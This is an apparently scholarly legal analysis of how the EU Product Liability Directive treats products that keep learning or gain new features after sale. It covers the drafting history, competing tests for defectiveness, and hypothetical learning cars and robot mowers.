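# Post-deployment learning as a factor in product defectiveness under the EU Product Liability Directive

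## What does Article 7(2)(c) say, and how did it come to say it?

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people hurt by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive, written when most goods stayed as they were on the day of sale. Many products now change after they are sold. For example, a car can gain a driving function overnight, and a heating controller can adapt to a household's habits.

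Under Article 7(2)(c), a court deciding whether a product was defective must take into account "the effect on the product of any ability to continue to learn or acquire ...". A product is placed on the market when it is first supplied on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays for it. It is put into service when it is first used in the course of business, if it has not already been placed on the market, as can happen with lifts, machinery and medical devices. A short name for this rule is the learning factor.

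The reason for the rule is in Recital 32. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the law but create no rules by themselves.) In the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the September 2024 version that the two institutions later signed, the recital is based on a legitimate expectation that software and algorithms are "designed in such a way as to prevent hazardous product behaviour". A manufacturer whose design gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" therefore "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The recital's sentence on liability can be read in more than one way, and the articles contain no equivalent.

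### The claim into which the rule fits

Liability under the PLD is no-fault liability, so it does not depend on how careful the manufacturer was. Article 10 requires the claimant to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. National law sets the standard of proof. Suppose the heating controller learns its household's routine and one night lets the water run hot enough to scald a tenant. She does not have to show that an engineer made a mistake, only that the controller was less safe than it should have been, that she was burned, and that the defect caused the burn. The learning factor bears on whether the controller was defective.

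Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The test is objective, and Recital 30 points courts to the expectations of the public at large rather than those of the tenant or the manufacturer. Under Recital 31, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by warning of everything that might go wrong. A notice in the manual that the controller "may behave unexpectedly as it learns" would not be enough by itself.

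Proof can be hard when the product is complicated and its maker holds all the records, and the PLD eases it with presumptions that the manufacturer may rebut. A court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

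A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, for instance because of technical complexity, and shows that what remains unproven is at least likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and adds that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty. But the ability to learn does not itself trigger a presumption, so a claimant who proves that a product kept learning after sale has proved a relevant circumstance and must still establish a defect.

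All this applies to software because Article 4 includes it in the definition of a product. Recital 13 specifies that software counts whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. Information does not count, which excludes e-books, media files and bare source code. The recital also treats the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act (the EU's safety rules for such systems), as a manufacturer, so a company that sells a diagnostic model to hospitals is in the same legal position as one that sells them beds. The PLD does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the resulting defects.

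The harms are narrower than the products. Only natural persons can claim for their losses, and only for damage of the kinds in Article 6. These are:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data serve professional purposes.

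Compensation covers the resulting material losses, and pain and suffering so far as national law allows. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination, which people often associate with AI, do not by themselves trigger liability. The PLD therefore covers a visitor's injuries if a home robot learns a new route and knocks them down the stairs. If a recruitment tool learns after sale to reject women, the PLD applies only where the rejection also causes a harm on the list, such as a recognised psychiatric injury. The women affected must otherwise rely on other law, which the PLD leaves untouched.

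The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. As first published, the directive applied to products marketed after 9 December, while Article 21 kept the 1985 directive in force for those marketed before 9 December. Read literally, this left goods first sold on 9 December under neither law. A corrigendum of 7 May 2026 closed this gap by changing the first date to 8 December. Which directive applies depends on when the product reached the market, not when the accident happened. A learning product first sold in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive even if what it learns in 2028 injures someone, unless a later change was large enough to make it legally a new product.

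### One circumstance among nine

Article 7(2) tells courts to take "all circumstances" into account and then names nine. Besides the learning factor they are:

- the product's presentation and characteristics, including its design, labelling and instructions;
- its reasonably foreseeable use;
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it;
- the moment when it reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it afterwards, the moment when that control ended;
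- relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity;
- any recall or other safety intervention;
- the specific needs of the intended users;
- for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, any failure to do so.

Article 7(2) does not rank the circumstances it lists. A court may find that a product kept learning and was safe, or that it was defective for reasons unrelated to learning.

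The learning factor is also worded neutrally. Courts must weigh the "effect" of the ability to learn, and that effect can be good. The manufacturer of a braking system that gets better at recognising cyclists after sale can invoke point (c) as readily as a claimant can. Article 7(3) gives the manufacturer some further protection by providing that the arrival of a better product or an update does not on its own make the earlier version defective. An improvement learned on the road does not prove that the car was unsafe when it left the factory.

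Article 6 of the 1985 directive also required courts to consider all circumstances, but it named only three: the presentation of the product, the use to which one could reasonably expect people to put it, and the time when the producer put it into circulation. The PLD requires judges to consider a product's capacity to learn, which they could already have done under the 1985 directive because its list was open too. The third of the old circumstances also suited learning products poorly, because it referred only to the moment when the producer released the product, and a product that learns may acquire its dangerous behaviour long after that.

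### From the expert group to the proposal

In 2018, before it proposed the directive, the European Commission set up an expert group on liability and new technologies. Part of that group published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* in November 2019. One concern in the report was whether an unpredictable deviation in a self-learning system's decisions could count as a defect. The report recommended that producers be liable, even without fault, for defects that appear after sale, as long as they still control updates to the technology. It also recommended denying them the development risk defence, which lets a producer escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawmakers later largely followed the first recommendation but not the second, and Article 11 keeps the defence.

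The difficulty of proving claims was a separate, more general concern. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a table of draft recitals circulated among the negotiators on 8 December 2023, contains a passage in which Parliament drew on the Commission's 2022 impact assessment to attribute 53% of rejected claims to difficulties in proving the defect and its link with the damage. An earlier Commission evaluation, published in 2018, had found that around 60% of claims between 2000 and 2016 succeeded. The Commission objected in a margin note that such references did not belong in recitals, and the final text omits them. The figures cover products of every sort, so they don't measure the effect of learning in particular. But a product that no longer behaves as it did on the day of sale would make both the defect and its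 link with the damage harder to prove.

### Who changed which words

The Commission adopted its proposal on 28 September 2022, alongside a proposal on fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. The proposal already included the learning factor, as Article 6(1)(c). Under the EU's ordinary procedure, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each settled a position before negotiating a common text. The Council's ambassadors approved its position on 14 June 2023, and a Council of the European Union document of June 2023 gives the full text. Parliament's position comes from a committee report, European Parliament (2023), dated 12 October. For the first joint negotiation after that, on 23 October, officials compared all the versions in a four-column table, a Council of the European Union document of October 2023. The row for Article 6(1)(c) shows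 where each part of the present wording came from.

| Version | Ability that courts must consider | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, September 2022 | "continue to learn" | "deployment" |
| Council, June 2023 | "continue to learn" | placing on the market or putting into service |
| Parliament, October 2023 | "acquire new features or knowledge" | placing on the market or putting into service |
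| Final text, 2024 | "continue to learn or acquire new features" | placing on the market or putting into service |

Both institutions removed the word "deployment", which the proposal had never defined. It could have meant, for example, the day a hospital took delivery of a system or the day it switched the system on for patients. Article 4 defines the replacement terms, and the PLD also uses them to fix the moment that matters for the defence that a defect arose only later and for the period after which claims expire. The change was probably tidying rather than policy, but it means that anything a product learns after its first supply counts, including what it learned from a first owner before a second one bought it.

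Only Parliament proposed "acquire new features", and the phrase widened the rule. A parking function added by a software update is a new feature even if the car has learned nothing. Parliament's version had its own weakness, because it dropped "continue to learn" and relied on "knowledge" to cover learning. The final text keeps the Council's phrase for learning, takes "new features" from Parliament and omits "knowledge". That omission seems to lose little, since a product that gains knowledge after sale has presumably learned.

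The rest of the list changed as well. The Commission proposed eight circumstances. Parliament wanted to delete the one about the specific expectations of end-users, which would have left seven. The Council kept it, replaced "expectations" with "needs", and added the circumstance about products meant to prevent damage, bringing the total to nine.

A smaller change replaced "its" with "any" in the recital. Every version of the article has "any ability", but the Commission, the Council and Parliament all wrote "its ability to learn" in the recital. The table of 8 December 2023 still had that wording on both sides, with no compromise yet in the third column. By 25 September 2024 the recital had "any ability to learn or acquire new features". The change brought the recital into line with the article, and a court seems unlikely to make much of it. The two texts still differ in that the article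 refers to an ability to "continue to learn" and the recital to an ability to "learn". A device that leaves the factory untrained and only begins learning in the customer's home fits the recital better, although the article's reference to new features would probably cover it anyway.

### The two passages from the Council

The Council made the two changes that matter most for learning products, both in the recitals. Its mandate added the sentence about unexpected behaviour to what was then Recital 23. Under the June 2023 version, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop such behaviour "remains responsible for behaviour that causes harm". Neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's report contained anything similar.

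Parliament, by contrast, had proposed a version of Recital 23 that would have had courts consider the software developer's "original intent" where ordinarily harmless software ends up in a product with higher safety expectations, such as a life-sustaining medical device. This would have made the developer's state of mind relevant to an otherwise objective test. A developer could have argued that it never meant its program for a ventilator, and a court would have had to give that argument some weight. The negotiators dropped Parliament's sentence and kept the Council's.

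The sentence appears in the final Recital 32 with different wording. "Remains responsible" became "should remain liable", and the opening "As such" became "Consequently". The "should" probably does not weaken the statement, since it is the usual form for recitals in EU law and someone appears to have applied it throughout. In the Council's mandate, for example, defectiveness "is determined" by reference to the safety that the public may expect, and in the final Recital 31 it "should be determined" that way. The recital on substantial modification changed in the same way. The move from "responsible" to "liable" matters more, if anything does. Elsewhere in the final recitals, a person is "responsible" for a product's compliance with safety rules and "liable" for damage, so the new wording makes it clearer that the sentence is about paying compensation.

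The Council also added a new Recital 29a, on products that change through software. A substantial modification is a change after sale large enough for the law to treat the product as new. Under the recital, such a modification may result from an update or upgrade, or occur "due to the continuous learning of an AI system". In either case, the modified product counts as reaching the market when the change actually happens. A product might therefore become a new one in law without anybody having decided to alter it. In December 2023 the Commission's compromise column repeated the Council's wording, with a note that it depended on agreement about the definition of a substantial modification. Parliament and the Council had already proposed nearly identical definitions, so this was not much of an obstacle. The passage is now Recital 40.

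Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 14 December 2023, and Parliament approved the text on 12 March 2024. The Council approved it on 10 October, the two institutions signed the directive on 23 October, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 18 November 2024.

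## When does a product's learning make it defective?

The learning factor covers "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features", but the PLD does not define learning or features. Products change after sale in at least three technically different ways, and this wording fits some of them better than others.

### Which systems count

Some systems change their own parameters, the numbers in a model that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. For example, a heating controller might adjust its model of the household every night. Such a controller "continues to learn" under any interpretation of that phrase.

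Other systems keep their parameters fixed and store memories instead. A chatbot may save a note that its user takes a certain medicine, and the software then adds the note to the model's input in later conversations. The better view is that such a product continues to learn, because the product is the whole service, not just the model, and its behaviour towards this user now depends on what it has recorded. An engineer might say that the model has learned nothing, since without its notes it would behave exactly as it did on the day of release, but a court need not use "learn" in that sense. If the chatbot stores a mistyped dose and repeats it in every later answer about the medicine, the danger comes from something the product acquired in use.

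A third kind of system changes only when its developer sends an update. It does not learn by itself, but it acquires a new feature when an update adds one. A court would deal with an update that only repairs a fault under the other circumstances in Article 7(2). In a mixed case, a carmaker might collect recordings from customers' cars, retrain the driving model at headquarters and send the result to every car. Each car has only received an update, but the product has learned from use. Given the word "any", a court seems unlikely to exclude this learning just because it took place on the manufacturer's computers.

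In *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, Izquierdo Grau (2026), a civil lawyer at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, argues that the learning factor should apply more narrowly, only to generative AI. He describes generative AI as systems that keep learning from their environment. In his view, products with other kinds of AI cannot change their characteristics once they are on the market, and so resemble ordinary pre-programmed software.

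This conflates generating content with learning after release. If a developer freezes a language model's parameters and gives it no memory, the model can still write new poems for years without learning anything. The heating controller learns every night but generates no text, images or other content. The European Law Institute (ELI), a non-profit body that works on the development of European law, gives a more dangerous hypothetical example in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). A social media platform's moderation system has wrongly learned over time to prefer home remedies with the longest treatment times, and a user injures her skin by following one. The system selects posts but doesn't write them, so on Izquierdo Grau's view the learning factor would not apply, even though faulty learning caused the injury.

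Perhaps "generative" is only his label for systems that learn in use. If so, his claim is sound but adds little, since a court has nothing to weigh under point (c) when a product cannot learn. The text of point (c) does not support a narrower reading. In *De nuevo sobre el defecto del producto*, a commentary on Article 7, Solé Feliu (2025) thinks the provision applies, at least at first sight, to every AI system, including both systems that work only from the data in their program and its updates and systems that gather new data as they run.

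### Stand-alone chatbots

Izquierdo Grau also doubts whether the PLD covers a chatbot that is not part of some other product. His example is a user with a fever who asks a chatbot for medical advice. He argues that the phone's manufacturer is not liable, because the chatbot does not determine the phone's safety or functioning and information is not a product. He is surely right about the phone. Wagner's *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022), an article on the Commission's draft, likewise rejects making smartphone manufacturers liable for the content of apps that users install. But the injured user would more naturally sue the company that provides the chatbot.

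The doubt is much weaker against that company, because Recital 13 includes software supplied as a service. Izquierdo Grau accepts that software is a product but adds that it must form part of a machine or device, a condition the recital does not contain. The harder problem is distinguishing software supplied as a service from a service that merely uses software, because Recital 17 excludes services as such.

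ELI proposes three routes by which a chatbot or similar offering could come under the PLD. The first is that the offering is itself software that the provider makes available to others. This depends on who uses the software, and ELI compares a dealer who sells a car with a taxi company that drives its passengers. To decide who the user is, ELI looks at who chooses the software for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the inputs and who checks the output. A person talking to a companion chatbot does all of these, so ELI considers the chatbot clearly a product.

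The second route covers software that a provider develops for its own use in the background. It relies on *Veedfald* (2001), in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the 1985 directive to a fluid that one hospital had made for use on a patient at another hospital under the same authority. The third route treats the app as the product and the online service behind it as a component. ELI is less sure of these two routes because the Court might find that they erase the line between products and services. Neither route should be necessary for a consumer chatbot.

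Information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court refused to apply product liability to harmful health advice printed in a newspaper. ELI would extend this rule to software that only displays what someone else wrote, but not to content the software generates. Under ELI's approach, the PLD would not apply if a platform displayed a user's recipe for a horseradish poultice with "eight hours" typed instead of "eight minutes", but it would apply if the platform's AI wrote the recipe and made the same mistake.

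In *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024), Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, may take a view less favorable to claimants than ELI's. He would exclude from the PLD an app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms. The two views are compatible if his app only stores text, like a field guide, but hardly if it identifies mushrooms from the user's photographs. ELI's distinction seems better for chatbots, because the advice does not exist until the software composes it. The Court has not yet decided the point. Even if it agrees with ELI, the user's decision to follow the advice may break the causal link between the answer and the injury, and national law determines whether it does.

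### How learning goes wrong

A claimant whose product is covered still has to identify what was wrong with it. Izquierdo Grau describes three possibilities:

- The data may be wrong, as when a system relies on outdated information.
- The algorithm may decide badly. His example is a navigation system that ignores traffic conditions and gives a slower route to a driver who asked for the fastest.
- The product may perform badly a new function that it learned only after sale.

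Only the last of these is specific to products that learn. A navigation system with a fixed program can also have an old map or fail to account for a traffic jam, and outdated data may indicate that a system has failed to learn. A slow route is also not a safety problem. ELI stresses that defectiveness concerns safety, not how well a product serves its purpose, so the error would matter only if it made the system unsafe, for example by sending a lorry over a bridge too weak to carry it.

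The classification is more useful for deciding who could have prevented the harm. Izquierdo Grau argues that in each case the manufacturer or AI provider can act, by correcting the data, improving the decisions or preparing the product for new functions. He reads the AI Act as requiring the provider of a high-risk system to govern the data the product learns from, even if the data come from users. These are good reasons to make the manufacturer the defendant, but they do not determine how safe the product had to be.

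### Three tests and one car

Article 7(1) sets the standard by what the public is entitled to expect, but the public may have no real expectations of a new technology. Pazos Castro (2025) makes this point about AI systems in *El carácter defectuoso del producto en la nueva Directiva europea 2024/2853*. A court would then have to decide what people ought to be able to expect. Pazos Castro thinks the wording of Article 7(1) favours that approach, but it gives judges wide discretion, and they may set the level lower or higher than what people actually expect.

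He also worries that the public's expectations lag behind the technology because they are based on earlier products. A sophisticated user may already expect more, but he concludes that if that user is hurt, the product is not defective as long as the general public does not yet share those higher expectations. He is writing about technology in general, but the problem is greater with a learning product, which may change faster than the public's expectations of it.

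Other Spanish scholars have proposed firmer tests. María Luisa Atienza Navarro compares the product with a human doing the same task. According to Solé Feliu, she proposes that a system's errors could be acceptable if its maker had repeated and checked its training before sale until it was considerably less dangerous than a human. Inmaculada Herbosa Martínez and Susana Navas Navarro, as Izquierdo Grau summarises them, would instead consider a product defective because of its algorithm's unpredictable behaviour if the manufacturer could have avoided or reduced that behaviour by using a reasonable alternative.

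Suppose a carmaker sells a driving system that keeps learning from the roads it uses. It causes half as many serious injuries per kilometre as human drivers. In one city, it learns from the surrounding traffic to leave very little room when overtaking cyclists, and one day it knocks a cyclist down.

The cyclist probably wins under the public expectations test. People may accept that a driving system will sometimes crash, but they can fairly expect it not to learn to drive in a way that any driving instructor would correct. The carmaker would reply that a well-informed public would accept a system that halves injuries. The court would have to decide whether the relevant expectation concerns the system's driving as a whole or how it overtakes cyclists, and Article 7 does not settle that.

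The comparison with humans favours the carmaker if the court looks at all driving. If it looks only at how the car overtakes cyclists, the system may well be worse than a careful human. Another difficulty is that Atienza Navarro's proposal concerns training and checks before sale, whereas this car acquired its habit afterwards, so it could have passed every check and still have become dangerous.

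Under the reasonable alternative test, the outcome depends on engineering evidence. If the carmaker could have set a minimum passing distance that no later learning could override, at little cost and without creating new dangers, the system is defective however good its overall record. If every such limit would have caused more crashes than it prevented, for example through sudden braking, the system is not defective. This test addresses what went wrong most directly, but it is also the most demanding for the cyclist, who would have to argue about the design of a system whose inner workings she has never seen. In the version the Commission described in 1999, the victim had to prove that a different design would have avoided the risk.

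EU lawmakers did not adopt the reasonable alternative test. According to Pazos Castro, they never seriously considered giving up the expectations standard. He thinks the alternative test partly reintroduces fault and would be a step backwards for consumer protection, though he allows that in some fields it might serve overall welfare better once innovation and prices are counted. According to ELI, Article 7(1) does not require anyone to examine the code or compare it with a correct version. A court can look at how the software behaves and consider whether the public could reasonably expect the risk not to exist.

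In a 2022 article, Wagner doubts that courts can stop there. He argues that most people expect "safety" but have never thought about its exact level or its effect on the price. Since nobody can provide absolute safety, a court has to compare the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. Wagner maintains this view for the final text, at least for design defects and failures to warn. National courts split over the question under the 1985 directive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice weighed risks against benefits in design defect cases, while France's Court of Cassation refused to do so for medicines. Until the Court of Justice rules on the question, German and French courts could reason quite differently about the cyclist's case.

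Under the Directive's present wording, public expectations must remain the legal standard, but the other two tests can serve as evidence of what the public is entitled to expect. The carmaker's omission of a cheap safeguard is strong evidence that people were entitled to expect better. An injury rate lower than that of human drivers is weaker evidence for the defence, because it describes average risk and the claim is about one dangerous habit.

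### What Recital 32 adds

The cyclist might hope to avoid all this by relying on the sentence in Recital 32 on liability for unexpected behaviour. On one reading, it is enough that the carmaker designed a car that learns, the car did something unexpected, and somebody was hurt. On the other, the cyclist must still show that the car was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

The car might instead swerve to avoid a running child, using a manoeuvre that it has learned and its engineers never predicted, and scrape a family's parked car. On the first reading, the carmaker pays because the behaviour was unexpected and caused damage. On the second, it probably does not, because the public would want the car to swerve.

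Some commentators lean towards the first reading. Izquierdo Grau writes that the manufacturer is liable for any behaviour or decision of the product while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Solé Feliu writes that the law places the risk of unexpected behaviour after sale on the manufacturer by treating the product as defective. But both still require a defect. Izquierdo Grau judges the ability to learn by the legitimate expectations of users. Solé Feliu observes that AI systems sometimes depart from the expected solution to learn, which need not mean that their design is defective. He expects it to be difficult to separate errors that the public should tolerate from genuine design defects. Courts would not need to make that distinction if all unexpected harmful behaviour led to liability.

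The second reading also fits the articles better. They require the claimant to prove a defect as Article 7(1) defines it, and learning is only one circumstance to weigh. The first reading would remove the defect requirement for one class of products, which no article does. A recital cannot remove it either, because the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions.

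Wagner reasons similarly about the PLD as a whole. Several recitals describe its liability as no-fault, but he derives the regime's real nature from its articles, above all the definition of defect. Liability would be truly strict if any product that caused damage counted as defective, but he writes that "this is not the law". ELI agrees that damage alone does not establish a defect.

Recital 32 still helps the claimant. It bases liability on the expectation of safe design, so harmful learned behaviour points to a defect where a sound design should have prevented it. ELI goes a little further and suggests that a potentially hazardous ability to learn "could be considered a defect" in itself. In the cyclist's case, the defect would be a design that, from the first day, let the system change its passing distance without limit.

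Wagner holds that a manufacturer is liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable when the product went on the market, which seems to conflict with a recital about unexpected behaviour. *All Agents Created Equal?*, a commentary on the Commission's draft, even connects the learning clause with the "development risks" of AI systems. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the carmaker need not have foreseen close overtaking in one particular city, and it could easily have foreseen that a car which learns from other drivers might learn their bad habits. Izquierdo Grau similarly refuses to equate learning with unexpected behaviour, since the manufacturer has trained the product to act within certain patterns, which limit how far its behaviour can count as unexpected.

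### Learning that makes a product safer

Point (c) is worded neutrally, so learning can also help the manufacturer's case. Izquierdo Grau writes that a capacity to learn may reduce risk, and he thinks the public may expect such products to adapt and correct their own mistakes. That expectation might also count against a carmaker whose system kept making the same mistake after hundreds of near misses.

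Suppose that a month after the accident the carmaker sends out an update that sets a minimum passing distance. Article 7(3) stops the cyclist from proving a defect by the update alone. Pazos Castro defends this rule because allowing such proof would discourage innovation, but he notes that the better version is still not wholly irrelevant. The update could matter alongside other evidence, such as engineers' records showing that the same limit was available and cheap before the accident.

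He also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was after learning that it happened. In medical studies he cites, doctors who already knew the correct diagnosis ranked it as most likely more often than doctors who did not. Similarly, a judge who has seen logs of the car edging closer to cyclists week by week may think that anyone could have predicted the collision. Pazos Castro recommends that judges reconstruct the chain of causes in their decisions and expressly consider how events could have turned out differently. But he does not want them to overcorrect, because some victims would then lose compensation they are entitled to.

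## Who is liable when the defect appears only after sale, and for how long?

A manufacturer places a robot mower on the EU market on 1 March 2027. The mower can receive software updates and learns from its own runs. Each autumn it brakes for harmless heaps of leaves, and its software gradually becomes slower to brake for anything low and soft. In July 2031 it fails to brake for a child lying on the lawn, although a new mower of the same model would have stopped, and the blades injure her leg.

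Even if a court agrees that a mower that behaves like this is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the manufacturer can still object that the machine was safe when sold and that the danger arose four years later, during use.

### When the court judges safety

This would have been a strong objection under the 1985 directive, because the court assessed defectiveness as of the time the producer released the product. Under Article 7(2)(e) of the PLD, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, the court instead considers the moment when that control ended.

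Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it supplies a component or modifies the product after sale, or authorises someone else to do so. It also has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", itself or through a third party. The mower's manufacturer would therefore have control even if it had never sent an update. It would still have control after announcing in 2030 that it no longer supports the model, as long as it could still send one. The PLD has no test for when this ability ends.

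In July 2031 the mower is still within the manufacturer's control, so the moment Article 7(2)(e) refers to has not yet come. Izquierdo Grau writes that courts must assess such a product once it has left the manufacturer's control, but this gives no assessment date when a child is injured before then. The sensible solution is to judge the mower as it was at the time of the accident, since nothing it learned afterwards could have caused her injury.

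He also cites Wagner's view that the later moment applies only to software, while courts should judge hardware as it was at the time of sale. The blade guard would then have to meet the expectations of 2027, and the obstacle detection those of 2031. This distinction is harder to apply if the manufacturer chose a light guard in 2027 because it relied on the software to brake.

### The later-defect defence

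Article 11(1)(c) lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, or that it arose later. The mower's manufacturer could try to prove this by testing how an unused mower reacts to a doll placed in front of it.

Article 11(2) takes the defence away if the defect is due to any of the following within the manufacturer's control:

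- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety;
- a substantial modification.

The article does not mention learning, but Recital 50 keeps manufacturers liable when software under their control causes a later defect, and it lists "machine-learning algorithms" alongside updates and upgrades. The mower's learned behaviour is part of its software, so the defence fails. It also fails because the manufacturer could have corrected the behaviour with an update and did not. Under Recital 51, the PLD does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that omits a necessary one still loses this defence.

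### A mower that nobody can update

If the mower instead has no connection or port for new software, and all its learning happens on its own processor, the manufacturer cannot update it. The court therefore assesses the mower as it was on 1 March 2027, when it still braked for children, and the manufacturer may again be able to use the later-defect defence.

The child has two replies. The first is that the manufacturer controls the learning software because it supplied that software. Recital 50 treats software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies it, and Article 4(5) also covers integrating a component. But if factory installation were enough, control over built-in software would never end, and the same recital starts from the position that a product normally leaves the manufacturer's control when it reaches the market. The narrower reading, that control requires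 more than factory installation, seems better, though the wording leaves room for argument.

Her stronger reply is that the mower was defective from the start, because its design on 1 March 2027 already allowed experience with leaves to weaken the braking for people. This fits the expectation of safe design in Recital 32. It also defeats the defence, because the manufacturer can no longer show that the defect arose later. The defence would still work if the design were sound and something else made the mower dangerous, such as a repairer fitting the wrong sensor.

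The child's task is harder than it was with the connected mower, where she could rely on the mower's behaviour in July 2031. She now has to show that the design fell below what the public could expect in March 2027. Other mowers of the same model that learned the same habit would be good evidence. Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, but it does so for products with particularly high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices. That reasoning suits a flaw in a shared design much better than a habit that one mower picked up in one garden.

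A manufacturer would be unwise to try to limit its liability by selling products it cannot update. It would be unable to correct dangerous learned behaviour before anyone was hurt, and a court could consider that when deciding whether the design was defective.

### Learning that nobody could predict

The manufacturer may also invoke the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect. Under Recital 52, this is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer's own engineers knew.

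The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. An engineer could probably have found it in 2027 by running the learning software through a few simulated autumns, even though nobody could have predicted then that this particular mower would stop braking for soft shapes by July 2031. The defence fits better where a product fails through a mechanism that no researcher has described and no known test would reveal.

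Article 11(1)(e) is awkwardly worded on timing because it refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer could choose, it would choose the state of knowledge in 2027, when the product reached the market, even if researchers had published the problem in 2029 and the manufacturer then had two years to send a correction. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports taking the later knowledge into account.

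Under Article 18, member states may also exclude the defence. They can keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be proportionate, serve a public interest and cover only specific categories of product. The state must also wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. One state could therefore exclude the defence for self-learning garden machines while another kept it.

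### Who else may have to pay

If another company made the mower's obstacle recognition software, and a defect in that software made the mower defective, Article 8 makes that company liable too. The child can then claim the full amount from either company, and national law governs how they divide it between them. The mower manufacturer may have agreed by contract not to seek repayment from the software supplier if the supplier is a micro or small enterprise.

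The supplier has a defence of its own if the fault lay in the mower's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. For example, the manufacturer might have switched off a setting in the supplier's software that prevents learning from affecting how the mower recognises people.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the child can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither in the EU, she can sue the company that stored and dispatched the mower. The shop that sold it is liable only if no such party in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. Article 11(2) depends on the manufacturer's control but removes the later-defect defence from every "economic operator", so an importer that cannot update the mower seems to lose the defence too.

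A business that retrains the mower may be liable as its manufacturer. Suppose a dealer buys used mowers, retrains their obstacle recognition on its own recordings without the manufacturer's consent, and resells them. Under Article 8(2), the dealer is liable as a manufacturer if the retraining was a substantial modification, unless it proves that the defect concerns a part it did not affect. Izquierdo Grau thinks the original manufacturer can then avoid liability if the change affected the AI system. The definition of control complicates this, because the original manufacturer may still be able to send updates to the retrained mower. Article 8(2) makes most sense if a modification counts as outside the manufacturer's control whenever the manufacturer neither made it nor agreed to it. Otherwise, the dealer could avoid liability while the manufacturer's update service kept running.

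The parents may also have been careless if the manufacturer sent a correction in May 2031 and they never installed it. Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation because of the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, and Recital 55 gives a neglected update as an example. If the mower had injured the father who ignored the update, he might receive less. But a child is not responsible for her parents, so on the wording of Article 13(1) their neglect is the omission of a third party and does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from them.

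### When learning creates a new product

A product that undergoes a substantial modification counts as new, which affects how long liability lasts. Article 4(18) first refers to product safety law. If the safety rules for a product define a substantial modification, that definition applies. If they set no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
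- it introduces a new hazard, alters the kind of hazard involved or makes the product riskier.

If this test applied to the mower, its new habit would clearly increase the risk, and the dispute would be about whether the manufacturer foresaw it. A risk assessment that described how the mower might learn to ignore soft obstacles would prevent the habit from counting as a substantial modification. A general remark that behaviour may change with use should not be enough, because the manufacturer must have foreseen "that change". The result is slightly perverse, since a thorough assessment makes a new liability period less likely. But if the manufacturer identified the danger and left it in place, the assessment would be strong evidence of a defective design.

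The mower probably falls under a different test, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, this regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a few weeks before the mower goes on sale. It excludes some household appliances for domestic use, and a manufacturer could argue that a garden mower is one. If the regulation applies, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain physical or protective measures. One such measure is a new protective device that requires changes to the existing safety control system. The mower may meet this last condition if it needs an extra bumper sensor wired into its safety controls, but not if retraining alone would cure its habit.

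More changes are also likely to be excluded under these rules because the manufacturer foresaw them. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the European agricultural machinery industry association CEMA, the risk assessment for self-evolving machines must consider how they behave after sale. Assessing more of that behaviour leaves less of it unforeseen.

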